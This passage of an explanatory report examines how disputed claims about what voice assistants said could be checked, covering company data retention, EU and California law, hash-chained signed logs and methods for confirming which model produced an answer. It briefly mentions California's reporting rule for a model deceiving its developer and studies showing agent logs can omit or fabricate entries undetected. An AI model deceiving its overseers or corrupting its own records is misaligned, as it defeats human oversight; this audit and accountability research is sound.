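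NHTSA also obtained nine Camrys from people who had complained, and would not accept cars whose essential electronics had already been replaced. The closest equivalent for a voice product would be access to the user's account and device, with consent. This is less useful than access to a car, because most of the product runs on the company's servers, and the company could replace the model overnight even if Dana's phone were preserved.

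Compulsory information requests are therefore especially important. An agency with NHTSA's powers could ask an assistant's maker for the stored conversation, similar complaints, and every change to the hidden instructions that week. It could also ask for a missing figure, the share of other conversations that contained similar sentences. The Federal Trade Commission used a comparable power in September 2025, when it ordered seven companies to answer questions about companion chatbots and children. But that was a broad study and gave Nasser and Hosterman no way to have a particular conversation investigated.

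Companies can be slow to answer such requests. In a current investigation, Tesla told NHTSA that it expected to process only ten incidents a week for some of the questions, and asked for more time. An agency would need to tell the company to preserve the relevant records immediately, even if the answers took months.

A standard recorder would make some requests unnecessary if it kept more than the system's interpretation of events. Toyota's accelerator reading showed what the computer received, which might differ from what the driver did. A transcript of the user's words has the same weakness, so the original audio would be a useful check, as the brake-light switch was in the Toyotas.

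## Who holds the records of a voice conversation, and who can see them?

Suppose a reporter asks Dana for the original audio five weeks after the bedtime conversation. If she was using ChatGPT's Live or Advanced mode, OpenAI has normally deleted it by then, because it keeps those clips for 30 days. The transcript stays in her chat history unless she deletes the chat. If she was using Standard mode, OpenAI deleted the audio as soon as transcription ended, even if it failed. Recordings that users choose to share for training may last longer, but a clip is unlikely to help Dana prove anything once OpenAI has separated it from her account.

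### What each company keeps

Other companies may still have the audio after five weeks. The table compares ChatGPT with three other products, described in Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and Tesla's *Grok*. It applies to adults with personal accounts.

| Product | What the company normally keeps | What changes this |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Live and Advanced | Audio for 30 days; transcript with the chat | Deleting the chat removes both, unless OpenAI needs them for safety, security or legal reasons |
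| ChatGPT Standard | Transcript only | Sharing audio for training |
| Alexa | Audio and text, apparently until the customer deletes them | The customer can choose 3 months, 18 months or no saved audio; with no saved audio, the text lasts 30 days |
| Gemini Live | Audio and transcript for 18 months | The user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit; if "Keep activity" is off, everything normally goes after 72 hours |
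| Grok in a Tesla | Tesla says it cannot connect conversations to a driver or car; xAI processes them under its own policy | Signing in to a Grok account, which syncs the history across devices |

The Alexa recordings cover what the customer asks. Amazon told the Cincinnati station WXIX, whose report WBBJ republished, that customers can use the privacy dashboard to listen to what Alexa heard and review how it responded. If Christine Hosterman's account saved recordings, the dashboard might have shown which of Stella's words Alexa mistook for a request, a detail missing from Amazon's explanation. The dashboard would probably have been much less useful to the family whose Echo made breathing noises, because the fault was in the sound of Alexa's answer, not in what it heard.

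Even after a user deletes a recording, Amazon may keep other data, including records of the actions Alexa took in response to a request. In Hosterman's case, these might include the attempt to start the camera feature.

Google makes Live audio fairly easy to get. A user opens the activity page, finds the chat and selects "Details" to play or download the audio. The page also shows which Gem, a customized version of Gemini, the user was talking to, so the record includes at least part of the persona information.

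Tesla says that conversations with Grok "remain anonymous to Tesla" and are not linked to the driver or the car, but in the next sentence it invites drivers to sign in and sync their history. xAI could hardly sync a history without connecting it to an account, so the promise of anonymity can only describe what Tesla sees. When Grok first reached the cars, Fortune (2025) pointed out that xAI states in its privacy policy that it collects personal information.

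If someone had signed in to Grok in Farah Nasser's car, the soccer debate might still be in that account's history. If the family used guest mode, xAI would have had to search for the conversation by its time and wording, assuming it had kept the text.

### What users can't download

The transcript and audio can show what the assistant said, but the records that would explain why it said it are harder to get. The help pages from OpenAI, Amazon and Google do not list the hidden instructions, the exact model version or the safety filter's decisions as data users can download. Google collects some relevant data, such as the model's "thinking steps", performance metrics and crash reports, but its guide to reviewing Live chats mentions only the transcript, the audio, and any files, images or video.

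OpenAI's data export has one file that a poster could use to show that a viral link came from her own account. For every conversation the user has shared, the file lists the link's ID, the conversation's ID and title, and whether the link was anonymous. Someone who used ChatGPT through an employer's Business workspace can't export anything.

### Why the company's staff may not have looked

When a company says it could not find a problem, its engineers may never have read the conversation. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs intermittently worsened answers from Anthropic's Claude models. Users complained, but the company's tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Anthropic explained that its privacy and security controls limit how and when engineers can see users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback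 (quoted in Willison, 2025). These controls protected users, but they also kept engineers from examining the bad answers they needed to find the bugs.

The hardware made the search harder still. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chips, a complication that InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) also emphasizes, and one of the bugs was specific to Google's chips. An engineer testing on another kind of chip would not have encountered that bug, even with an exact copy of the user's question. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company had identified the causes by September 12 and published its explanation five days later.

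Something similar happened in the spring of 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

- On March 4, the company reduced the default amount of reasoning, and it reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26, it introduced a bug that made Claude repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for more than an hour. It fixed the bug on April 10.
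- On April 16, it added a hidden instruction to keep answers short, and removed it four days later, after a broader test showed a 3% drop in performance.

Anthropic doesn't say that privacy controls slowed this investigation. Its staff could not reproduce the problems at first, and two unrelated changes had hidden the idle-session bug from them. Even after that, they took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. An engineer who opened a new session and asked a question would have seen nothing wrong, just as the forty strangers without Dana's ghost-story note saw nothing wrong.

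Fortune (2026) reports that users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response, and quotes one who accused the company of pretending nothing was wrong. Their reaction is understandable, but a company whose tests find nothing can honestly give much the same answer as one that is hiding a fault. Anthropic says users made the fixes possible by sending feedback from inside the tool or posting specific examples that others could reproduce.

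Both episodes involved many complaints about text over several weeks. Engineers would have much less reason to investigate one complaint about one spoken sentence, so Dana should report the conversation through the product as well as on social media. Her report may also preserve some of the evidence. If a customer tells Alexa to report an issue, Amazon keeps a copy of the related text even if the customer later deletes the chat. If a Gemini user with "Keep activity" off sends feedback, Google collects the feedback and the user's last 24 hours of chats. Google keeps staff-reviewed material for up to three years.

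Getting this help may mean that strangers read a whole day of the user's private conversation. Google also disconnects the reviewed copy from her account, so she may not be able to get it back. She should download her own copy before sending the report.

### How outsiders can get the record

The simplest way to get the record of a conversation is to ask the user for it. A reporter can sit beside the user, watch them sign in and download the conversation, and take a copy immediately. The user could still have staged the conversation, but they would have little chance to edit the file.

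If the company doesn't offer a download, privacy law may help. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can demand a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. The company has one month to respond and can take two more if the request is complicated. California's privacy law allows 45 days, which a company can extend by another 45. Nasser could have asked xAI for her data under Canadian law, which generally allows 30 days. But if she had used guest mode, xAI could have replied that it couldn't tell which conversation was hers.

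When retention periods are short, a recording can be deleted before these deadlines. If Dana requests her audio ten days after the conversation and OpenAI answers a month later, the 30-day limit will have passed. She would get the clip only if the company set it aside when her request arrived, so she should ask for that in the request.

An access request is also limited to information about the person who makes it. A saved note that Dana's family likes ghost stories clearly qualifies. A filter's decision about her conversation probably should qualify too, though a company might resist. Hidden instructions that every user's assistant receives are not about Dana, so a company would probably refuse to hand them over.

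Regulators can demand more, as the Federal Trade Commission did in its 2025 order about companion chatbots. The EU's AI Office now has similar powers. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent summary of the 2026 amendments to the EU's AI Act, the office has been able since July 27 to request information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose fines. It can also impose penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover for each day a breach continues. The office supervises whole models, so it is more likely to investigate how often an assistant frightens children than to determine what one assistant said in Dana's house.

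In a lawsuit, each side can make the other hand over relevant records, a process called discovery. A court can also stop a company from deleting them. In May 2025, a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers wanted them as evidence in a copyright case. The order covered chats that users had deleted, and OpenAI had to keep storing new ones until September. The publishers then asked for 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that this would invade the privacy of people uninvolved in the case, but the court ordered it to hand over the conversations, and a second judge upheld that decision in January 2026.

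In another case, the dispute was about context. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI and quoted conversations they had found on his phone. OpenAI replied that they had quoted selectively, and gave the court fuller transcripts under seal. The judge and both sides could compare the quotations with the fuller transcripts, but the public could not. Discovery also requires a lawsuit, and few families would sue over one sentence that caused no lasting harm.

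Researchers can sometimes get statistics without seeing any conversations. Anthropic has let outside partners study Claude's use through Anthropic Insights, a system that sorts conversations into groups and returns a description and a count for each. The partners choose the questions, and Anthropic can review the results only for limited reasons, such as protecting users' privacy. A voice company could use a similar system to provide the missing denominator. These statistics would not establish whether Dana's exchange happened, and a sentence that occurs ten times among millions of conversations might not get its own group.

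### What the law requires in December 2026

None of the main AI laws in the EU or California clearly requires an ordinary voice assistant to keep a log that a user could inspect. The EU's AI Act comes closest, by requiring high-risk AI systems to record events automatically and their providers to keep the logs for at least six months. These duties have not started yet. The European Union's amended *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* sets their start dates as December 2, 2027 for systems with listed uses, such as hiring and policing, and August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay.

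Most voice assistants will not count as high-risk even then. General conversation is not a listed use, though a product intended to recognize emotions from voices could qualify. AI inside a regulated product counts as high-risk mainly if it performs a safety function, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) excludes systems intended solely for user assistance or convenience. Grok can't give commands to a Tesla, so it would almost certainly fall outside these rules. The status of AI toys is less clear, because toys are regulated products and the AI Act also covers some products that are themselves AI systems.

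Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act generally requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The article has applied since August 2, 2026, but it probably has little practical effect yet, because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Even then, a frightening remark would rarely qualify, since a serious incident means something like a death, serious harm to health or property, or a violation of fundamental rights.

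Article 73 does have one rule that would be useful for voice products. A provider investigating an incident may not alter the system in a way that could affect later investigation of the cause until it has informed the authorities. Amazon quickly changed how Alexa responds to requests for Show and Tell on a child profile. The change was better for children, but nobody outside Amazon could then test the old behavior. Under a rule like Article 73, Amazon would have had to notify a regulator first.

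Since August 2025, a separate part of the AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. This requirement could cover a model behind a voice assistant even if the assistant itself is not high-risk, but it too concerns serious harm.

California's incident-reporting law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and has an even higher threshold. Developers of the largest models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a loss of control that injures someone, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The public can also submit reports, but neither Nasser's nor Hosterman's complaint would have qualified.

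SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, took effect on the same day and is more relevant to these cases. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from telling the child to engage in sexually explicit conduct. From July 2027, they must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but these reports won't include logs of disputed conversations. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so the law may help investigators most by making discovery possible.

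SB 243 exempts stand-alone smart speakers that neither sustain a relationship across conversations nor tend to provoke an emotional response. The exemption fits the Alexa of 2018 quite well, but much less clearly fits a version with memory and a persona called Sweet.

Most rules specific to toys are still to come. The EU's new Toy Safety Regulation will require manufacturers to consider risks to children's mental health from digital toys, but it does not apply until August 2030.

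### The case for deleting recordings

Keeping every conversation for years would give Dana more evidence, but the company would also be storing a great deal about people who never complain. Many of the 150 million people who talk to ChatGPT each week discuss their health, their marriages or their children. Some of the people in the recordings never agreed to be recorded. Google asks Gemini users to get permission before recording others, but Dana's daughter is too young to give it, and a guest may not know the phone is recording. Gemini can also start by accident when it detects a sound like "Hey Google", and the recording may include the few seconds before that.

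Stored recordings can also leak. In 2019, a contractor gave the Belgian broadcaster VRT more than a thousand recordings from Google's voice assistant, including 153 of conversations the device should never have recorded. In January 2026, security researchers found that the toy maker Bondu had left about 50,000 transcripts of chats with children open to anyone with a Google account. Those transcripts would have been excellent evidence in a dispute about what the toy had said, but they also contained children's names and details of their families.

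US regulators have treated long retention as a harm in itself. In 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle the Federal Trade Commission's allegations that it had kept children's Alexa recordings too long and undermined parents' requests to delete them. Amazon responded that parents could choose how long it kept the recordings, or whether it kept them at all. US children's privacy rules also encourage immediate deletion by letting a company process a child's spoken request without the parents' prior consent if it uses the audio only to respond and then deletes it at once. A toy maker that follows this rule will therefore have no audio to check when a parent complains.

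The copyright case against OpenAI also shows why a promise to keep records only for investigating complaints would not be enough to protect users. Once the conversations were stored, the publishers could ask a court for them, and so could a divorce lawyer or the police. The order removed a protection that users had reasonably relied on when they deleted their chats.

Routine deletion also has a drawback, mainly for people who complain. Once the audio is gone, no one can contradict a company that denies a true report, and an honest company can't disprove a false one. But this affects a tiny share of conversations, while long retention exposes all of them, so a short default retention period seems right for audio.

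A complaint should then stop the deletion of that one conversation. Amazon and Google already keep some data for their own use when a user sends feedback. A better system would let Dana press a button to preserve the audio and the rest of the record, and give her the right to a copy. The loss of privacy would be small because she would be choosing to preserve her own conversation, although her daughter's voice would still be in it. A 30-day limit would give Dana plenty of time if she complained the next morning, but it would be too short for a parent who discovers a disturbing conversation on a child's account two months later.

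## What would a voice product have to log to make a claim checkable?

Somebody has to decide what goes into the record before Dana can press a button to preserve it. The law gives little guidance. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, notes that even the EU's logging rule for high-risk systems doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim. An international standard for AI logs, ISO/IEC 24970, was still at the final-draft stage in September 2026. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) treats the legal duties as a minimum that investigators can expect, and warns against planning only for compliance.

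Zhao's approach is to define the claim before anyone opens the log. The parties should agree on the policy the product was supposed to follow, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "My phone threatened my daughter" specifies almost none of this. A checkable version would be: "Between 7:40 and 7:50 p.m. on December 3, the assistant on Dana's account said it would be watching her daughter sleep, and nobody had told it to play a character." The assistant's audio could show whether it said this, but checking whether anyone had told it to play a character requires everything the model received.

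If the company replies that its assistant never says such things to children, one authenticated recording would contradict the claim, but supporting it would take evidence that the log covers every conversation. If a necessary record is missing, Zhao wants the auditor to call the claim undecidable and name the record that would have settled it. For Farah Nasser's report about Grok, that record would be the audio of the soccer debate.

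### The fields

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends storing the inputs and outputs of every component, including filters, so that investigators can see what each one contributed. For a voice product, that would mean logging roughly the following.

| Field | Dispute it could settle |
|---|---|
| Microphone audio, and what made the product start listening | What the user said, such as which of Stella's words Alexa took for a request |
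| The assistant's audio, and how much of it the device played | What the assistant said, including sounds missing from a transcript, such as the breathing during the Spanish count |
| Time, from both the server and the device | Whether the exchange came before the first viral report |
| Version of every model and of the app | Which model miscounted Husk's letters |
| Hidden instructions | Whether the company had asked for the behavior |
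| Persona, and when someone selected it | Whether Gork was active in Nasser's car, and since when |
| Memory items used, and the conversation each came from | Whether an old ghost game influenced the answer, and who started it |
| Tool calls, their results and hand-offs to other models | Whether the remark was a garbled notice from the baby camera |
| Filter decisions | Whether the toy rabbit's line about killing came from the model or from a safety filter |
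| Sampling settings and random seed | Whether the answer was likely or a fluke, and whether a rerun gives it again |

A model's name isn't enough to identify it. Alimoğlu (2026) warns in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* that a provider may keep the name but change the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how a model behaves. Overlooked settings matter too. In an early run of Alimoğlu's experiment, a program picked up settings from the computer it was running on, and two honest attempts to reproduce one answer scored 0.95 apart.

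Most of these fields take up little space. The full hidden instructions for GPT-Live might be 65 kilobytes, but if thousands of users get the same instructions, the company can store them once and put a short fingerprint in each log.

### From a hash to a receipt

A log proves little if the company can edit it undetected. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the usual remedy to Haber and Stornetta's decades-old work on time-stamping documents, and a version of it now protects the public logs of website security certificates. A voice product could apply it in four steps.

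1. **Hash each entry.** A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any data into a 32-byte number, which serves as a fingerprint. The same data always give the same hash, while changing one bit gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make different data with the same hash.
2. **Chain the hashes.** The server joins each entry's hash to the previous link of the chain and hashes the two together: link 40 = SHA-256(link 39 + hash of entry 40), where "+" means placing one after the other. If someone alters entry 40 later, link 40 changes, and so does every link after it.
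3. **Sign the newest link.** The company creates a digital signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Without that private key, a prankster can't build a chain and pass it off as the company's.
4. **Give the signed link to the user.** A company with the only copy could still alter entry 40, recompute the later links and sign again. So every ten seconds or so during the conversation, the server sends the phone a receipt with the newest link, the time and the signature. If the company rewrites the log, the new chain won't match the receipt.

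*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes signed receipts of this kind for streamed language model answers. The chain starts from a hash of the user's request, and signed checkpoints can arrive while the answer is still streaming. If the connection breaks, the user can still verify everything up to the last checkpoint.

*Security and Non-Repudiation for Voice-Over-IP Conversations*, by Hett, Kuntze and Schmidt, describes a method for signing internet phone calls about one second of sound at a time. The method links both directions of the call in a single chain, so that nobody can move an answer to follow a different question. A voice assistant needs the same protection, because "yes, of course" can be harmless or alarming depending on what came before it.

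*VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest chatbot design, which logs text. Each entry contains the prompt, the answer, the model's settings, any files and the time. The user's device and the server both sign the account's records, so neither side can later disown them. If the user deletes a conversation, a marker replaces it, so an auditor can see that something was there. In a prototype, the security data added 0.9% to the storage needed for 21 kilobytes of text.

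### Dana's goodnight, verified

Suppose Dana's conversation lasts ten minutes, and the product records her microphone and the assistant's voice as separate tracks, each at 24 kilobits a second. Each track takes up 1.8 megabytes (24,000 bits × 600 seconds ÷ 8 bits per byte), for a total of 3.6 megabytes. The server cuts the tracks into two-second pieces of 6,000 bytes, which makes 600 audio entries across both. The hidden instructions, persona, memory items and other events add, say, 20 more.

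At 32 bytes each, the 620 hashes come to 19,840 bytes, about half a percent of the audio's size. Before hashing an entry, the server adds a 16-byte random number to it. Otherwise an outsider could hash guesses such as "persona: Sassy" until one matched.

Dana's phone needs to keep only the last receipt, because its link depends on every earlier entry. The receipt is 120 bytes, with 32 for the link, 64 for the signature, and 24 for the time and a conversation number.

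The assistant makes its remark 7 minutes and 12 seconds into the conversation. Dana presses "report", which saves the whole log, and decides to publish 12 seconds of the assistant's track. She keeps the microphone track private because her daughter's voice is on it. The app builds a file containing the six pieces of audio (36,000 bytes), their random numbers, the hashes of the other 614 entries (19,648 bytes) and the receipt. The file is about 56 kilobytes, smaller than many screenshots.

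A reporter can now check the excerpt without asking the company for anything except its public key:

1. Check the signature on the receipt.
2. Hash the six pieces of audio with their random numbers, and put the results in their places among the other 614 hashes.
3. Recompute the chain from the first entry to the last.
4. Compare the final link with the one in the receipt. If they match, play the audio.

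If Dana had changed "watching over her" to "watching her", that piece's hash would change and the final link wouldn't match. The check also works after the company has deleted its copy. For recordings that last many hours, the company could arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree, which combines them in pairs until only one is left. Showing that one of Dana's 620 entries belongs in the tree would take ten hashes, or 320 bytes.

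A genuine video of the phone, filmed from across the bedroom, would still fail a hash check. *SpeechVerifier* (2025) found that harmless processing changes a cryptographic hash as much as tampering does, and re-recording changes nearly every bit of the audio. The reporter can instead listen to the video and the logged audio and check that the words and pauses match.

If Dana has lost her phone and only the clip survives, a watermark might help. *MerkleSpeech* (Ono, 2026) hides an identifier in each two-second piece of speech, which software can use to find the signed record the sound came from. A separate fingerprint then shows whether the piece has changed. A clip filmed in a room might still lead to the right record, but it would fail the fingerprint check, because the version Ono tested rejects any change to the sound's spectrum.

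A screenshot of a transcript could include a receipt as a QR code. In tests reported in *aiAuthZ* (2026), 94% of such codes still worked after being shared through various channels. But checking those codes requires the issuer's secret key, so a voice product would do better to put a signature that anyone can verify in its codes.

The reporter has verified that the assistant said the words, but the 614 hidden entries could include Dana's son asking for a ghost. Reports of abuse in encrypted messaging have the same weakness. Facebook has long let users prove that they received a particular message, but someone can report the reply and leave out what provoked it. In *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging*, Namavari and Ristenpart (2025) add counters that show the order of the reported messages and how many are missing between them. Dana's excerpt also has visible gaps, so the reporter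 should ask to hear the whole conversation in confidence before writing that nobody prompted the remark.

### What a perfect chain can leave out

A hash chain protects entries only after they are logged. If the company never logs the ghost-story note, or logs a false set of hidden instructions from the start, every hash and signature will still be valid.

*Hearsay* (2026) tested this on AI agents. Zhao reports that a hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software flagged none of the 28 omissions and fabrications the researchers introduced, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. The best AI examiner noticed only half of the alterations, so careful reading is a poor substitute for a second log. In all 16 agent frameworks the researchers audited, only the software running the agent wrote its record.

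The user's device can provide a second record of a conversation. A phone records one audio track and receives the other, so it can hash both and reject a receipt that doesn't match. This works best if the phone's operating system does the hashing, because the company under suspicion makes the app. With an Echo, Amazon makes the device too, so outside experts would need to inspect its software.

The phone can't check the hidden instructions, the memory items or the filter's decisions, because it normally doesn't receive them. Guan acknowledges that a receipt doesn't prove that there was no hidden prompt or that particular weights were used.

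### Did that model give that answer?

An auditor with access to the model can test the hidden entries by feeding them back in and checking whether the model produces the logged answer. Rounding differences make exact matches unreliable, so researchers have developed checks that tolerate these differences.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) fingerprints the model's internal calculations. For every 32 tokens of output, the provider saves the 128 largest numbers from the model's last layer, compressed into 258 bytes. The verifier runs the same text through the model and compares the numbers. In reruns without tampering on different chips and software, at most 28 of the 128 numbers differed, and the researchers set the limit at 38. When they added hidden instructions, such as an order to praise tacos in every answer, at least 67 differed. The method made no errors in their tests.

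This is encouraging for disputes about hidden instructions, but Ong and colleagues warn that small changes to a prompt are much harder to detect. A one-line note about ghost stories among thousands of words of instructions might be such a change. The method also can't show how the provider chose the words, so a dishonest provider could write any answer, run it through the right model afterward, and save a valid fingerprint.

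*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses the random seed to check the choice of words. A verifier with the same seed, model and context should pick almost the same tokens, and in the paper's tests more than 98% matched exactly. When a token doesn't match, the method measures how far its score fell below that of the verifier's choice. If a rounding error caused the mismatch, the gap is usually small.

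With 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a copy whose weights had been compressed to 4 bits, scoring above 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The standard version of the test sometimes missed the smallest changes, such as raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, when the honest runs came from different kinds of chips.

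Dana's sentence has about a dozen tokens. If each has a 98% chance of matching, independently of the others, all twelve will match about 78% of the time. That would be useful evidence, but Karvonen and colleagues designed the method to judge large batches, and they don't claim it can settle a dispute about one sentence.

The log also has to show that the company didn't choose the seed afterward. Suppose the company wants to hide the ghost-story note and blame bad luck. In the invented figures for Dana's goodnight, "watching" has a 1 in 1,000 chance without the note. If the product uses a new seed for each answer, the company could try about a thousand seeds, find one that gives "watching", and log that one. It couldn't do this if the first receipt, sent before Dana spoke, contained a hash of the seeds. The product would also have to log each seed's answer number so that the company couldn't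 swap the seeds.

Both methods require the model's weights, which OpenAI and Amazon don't publish for their voice products. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes that a provider publish a hash of its secret weights and log about 1 kilobyte per token. Auditors would send ordinary-looking questions, then reveal themselves and demand proof that the promised model had answered. This would discourage routine cheating, but it wouldn't test Dana's conversation.

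A zero-knowledge proof could show that a computation was correct without revealing the weights, but generating one is still very slow. Ong and colleagues cite a system that needs 986 seconds per token for a fairly small model. At that rate, Dana's sentence would take more than three hours. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by proving only randomly chosen parts of the calculation, for models with up to 70 billion weights. Its guarantee covers a particular set of weights, so someone still has to confirm that those weights are the model the company advertises.

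Another approach is to remove the rounding differences. *EigenAI* (2026) reports identical results across 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of chip. On a different type of chip, the model's raw scores differed by about 0.0000001. *Vosti* (2026) explains that repeatable results require both repeatable chip calculations and software that groups requests and reuses earlier work in a way that gives the chips the same input every time.

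None of these tests used a speech model, and there seems to be no published method for verifying that a speech model produced a particular recording. *TTS-Guard* (2026) comes closest, but it determines whether somebody has copied a text-to-speech model. In a cascade, auditors could apply TOPLOC or DiFR to the text stage, but this would not have helped verify the breathing noises in Alexa's counting, because that fault was in the speech engine. The idea behind DiFR might work for speech-to-speech models that sample pieces of sound the same way they sample words. With a full-duplex model, the log would also have to record exactly when each fragment of the user's speech reached the model.

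### Keeping the evidence without keeping everyone's conversations

A complete log of a family's evenings is also a surveillance record. Removing names doesn't solve the privacy problem. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from pseudonymized data. Voice recordings are even harder to anonymize.

With user-held keys, the company stores the log encrypted and only Dana can unlock it. The company still processes her speech unencrypted during the conversation, so she has to trust it not to keep another copy. Deleting is easy because the company can clear an entry's encrypted contents and keep its hash without invalidating the chain, as *aiAuthZ* shows.

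A rolling buffer keeps recent conversations on the phone and erases them after a set time unless the user presses "report". Thirty days of both audio tracks, at ten minutes a day, would take up 108 megabytes, which is less than many apps use. The server could send the hidden instructions in a form that Dana can store but only an approved auditor can read.

Storing the evidence with a third party protects it from both sides. Hett and colleagues allow for an outside archive, though giving the third party only the hashes would be safer. *VET Your Agent* (2025) goes further by having a notary witness the encrypted traffic between a user and a model's server, without learning its contents or needing the provider's help. The simplest version took about 3 seconds per message, which is too slow for a spoken conversation.

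The fourth design, used in the worked example, is a proof that reveals a single excerpt. The table shows whether people could abuse each design and how it would affect someone, such as a babysitter, who never agreed to be recorded.

| Design | Dishonest user | Dishonest company | Bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-held keys | Can't alter the log, but can refuse to unlock it | Can't read the stored log later, but can delete it or omit hidden entries | The company can't replay the stored voice, but the user can |
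| Rolling buffer on the phone | Can't forge entries, but can let an awkward conversation expire | Can't delete the phone's copy, but can omit hidden entries | Most recordings soon disappear |
| Third party stores the full log | Can't destroy it after making a complaint | Can't rewrite it, but can send a false log to begin with | One more organization has the recording |
| Proof of one excerpt | Can leave out the setup, but the gap is visible | Can't deny the excerpt | The microphone track can stay private |

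A rolling buffer with signed receipts and excerpt proofs seems the best combination for a home assistant. The company would keep almost nothing, Dana could prove what the assistant said, and a third party could hold the hashes for a few cents. The main weakness is that the user controls the evidence. If Dana posts an accusation and then lets the recording expire, the company can't disprove her story. Readers could reasonably hold that against her if the button was easy to find and she knew about it.

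None of these designs gets the babysitter's consent. Hett and colleagues write that everyone involved must agree to a recording, and that the record should include their agreement. A spoken notice could work for a phone call, but hardly anyone would tolerate one every time a guest walked into the kitchen. Separate tracks help only partly, because the assistant may repeat what the babysitter said.

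Signed logs also create a risk for users. *Outside Looking In* (2022) points out that once a moderator can verify a reported message, the sender can no longer deny having sent it. If Dana tells her assistant about an affair, a signed recording would be much stronger evidence in a divorce than an ordinary transcript. This is a good reason to leave the microphone track unsigned by default and store its hash privately on the phone, even though that would make a complaint about a misheard request harder to prove.

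### Beyond any log

A log can't include what people said while the microphone was off. Dana and her son could plan a hoax in the kitchen, then give the assistant an innocent-sounding cue they know produces spooky answers, and the log would show no sign of the plan. The microphone track also doesn't establish who was speaking, so a recording of the son could pass for the son. Finally, the log shows what sound the phone played, but not whether Dana heard "watching her" over a running bath or whether her daughter was awake to hear it.

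Even a complete record doesn't settle who is to blame. Zhao makes a similar point about a person who clicks "approve" on an agent's email, where the log records the click but not what the person understood. If Dana once agreed to let the assistant remember her family's games, the log may record her consent, but she probably didn't imagine a ghost joke at bedtime. To judge whether the company should have foreseen the joke, an investigator would have to search its files for earlier complaints, test results and evidence of what its staff knew when they designed the memory feature.

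## How should researchers, journalists and companies weigh a new report?

Early accounts of AI incidents often contain errors. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) collected 253 reported incidents involving AI agents, then used other AI agents to compare each record with the most detailed source they could open, such as a company's own investigation or the victim's account. This led to corrections in 76 records, and the better source contradicted two other records. A headline can blame an agent for a mistake that people made. Few reports about voice products get such an investigation, so the first headline may be the only account most people see, and it should claim no more than the evidence supports.

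### Wording that matches the evidence

The grades below are a proposal, and no news organization or regulator has adopted them.

| Wording | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| Alleged | A reporter has spoken to someone who took part in the conversation or heard it, and knows which product it was and roughly what it said |
| Recording authenticated | The reporter has played the audio from the user's account, or the company has confirmed that its record contains the words |
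| Reproduced | Someone other than the user got the same behavior under matched settings, without leading the assistant, and published every try |
| Explained by the company | The company accepts that the exchange happened and names a cause, but shows no evidence for it |
| Cause confirmed from logs | The log shows the suspected cause at work, and replays with and without it give different results |

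A report doesn't have to pass through these grades in order. An authenticated recording shows that the assistant said something once, while a successful reproduction shows that it can say it. An article can give both results: "The recording is authentic, but a tester did not get the same answer in 40 tries." None of the first three grades shows that the assistant spoke unprompted, which requires separately checking the whole conversation and the settings.

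Farah Nasser's report about Grok would stay at "alleged", however believable she is. Christine Hosterman's would be "explained by the company". LADbible's *Mum throws away Alexa after creepy question it asked four-year-old daughter* includes Amazon's explanation that the device "likely" tried to start a camera feature. An article that drops "likely" presents Amazon's inference as a finding. When a case falls between two grades, the weaker wording is safer. Shaffer Shane and colleagues gave the same rule to the model that scored their posts.

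Skeptical wording needs evidence too. If a behavior doesn't recur in 40 tries, "not reproduced in 40 tries" is accurate, while "debunked" overstates the result. Calling a clip staged requires either a log showing the setup or an admission. In BGR's *Viral Video Of TikToker Using AI To Catch Cheating Boyfriend*, for example, the woman who made the clip says that she cloned her boyfriend's voice for under $5 and that the video was a fictional prank. She was surprised by how many people had believed it.

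The grade can change as evidence arrives, so an article should give the date of its latest check. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* similarly recommends that formal incident reports have initial, follow-up and final versions, and that they label each input as known, estimated or unknown. McNeal did this informally when Alexa got stuck on "la" by writing that the cause was unclear, attributing the theory about a recent update to users, and promising to add Amazon's answer.

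### The first few days

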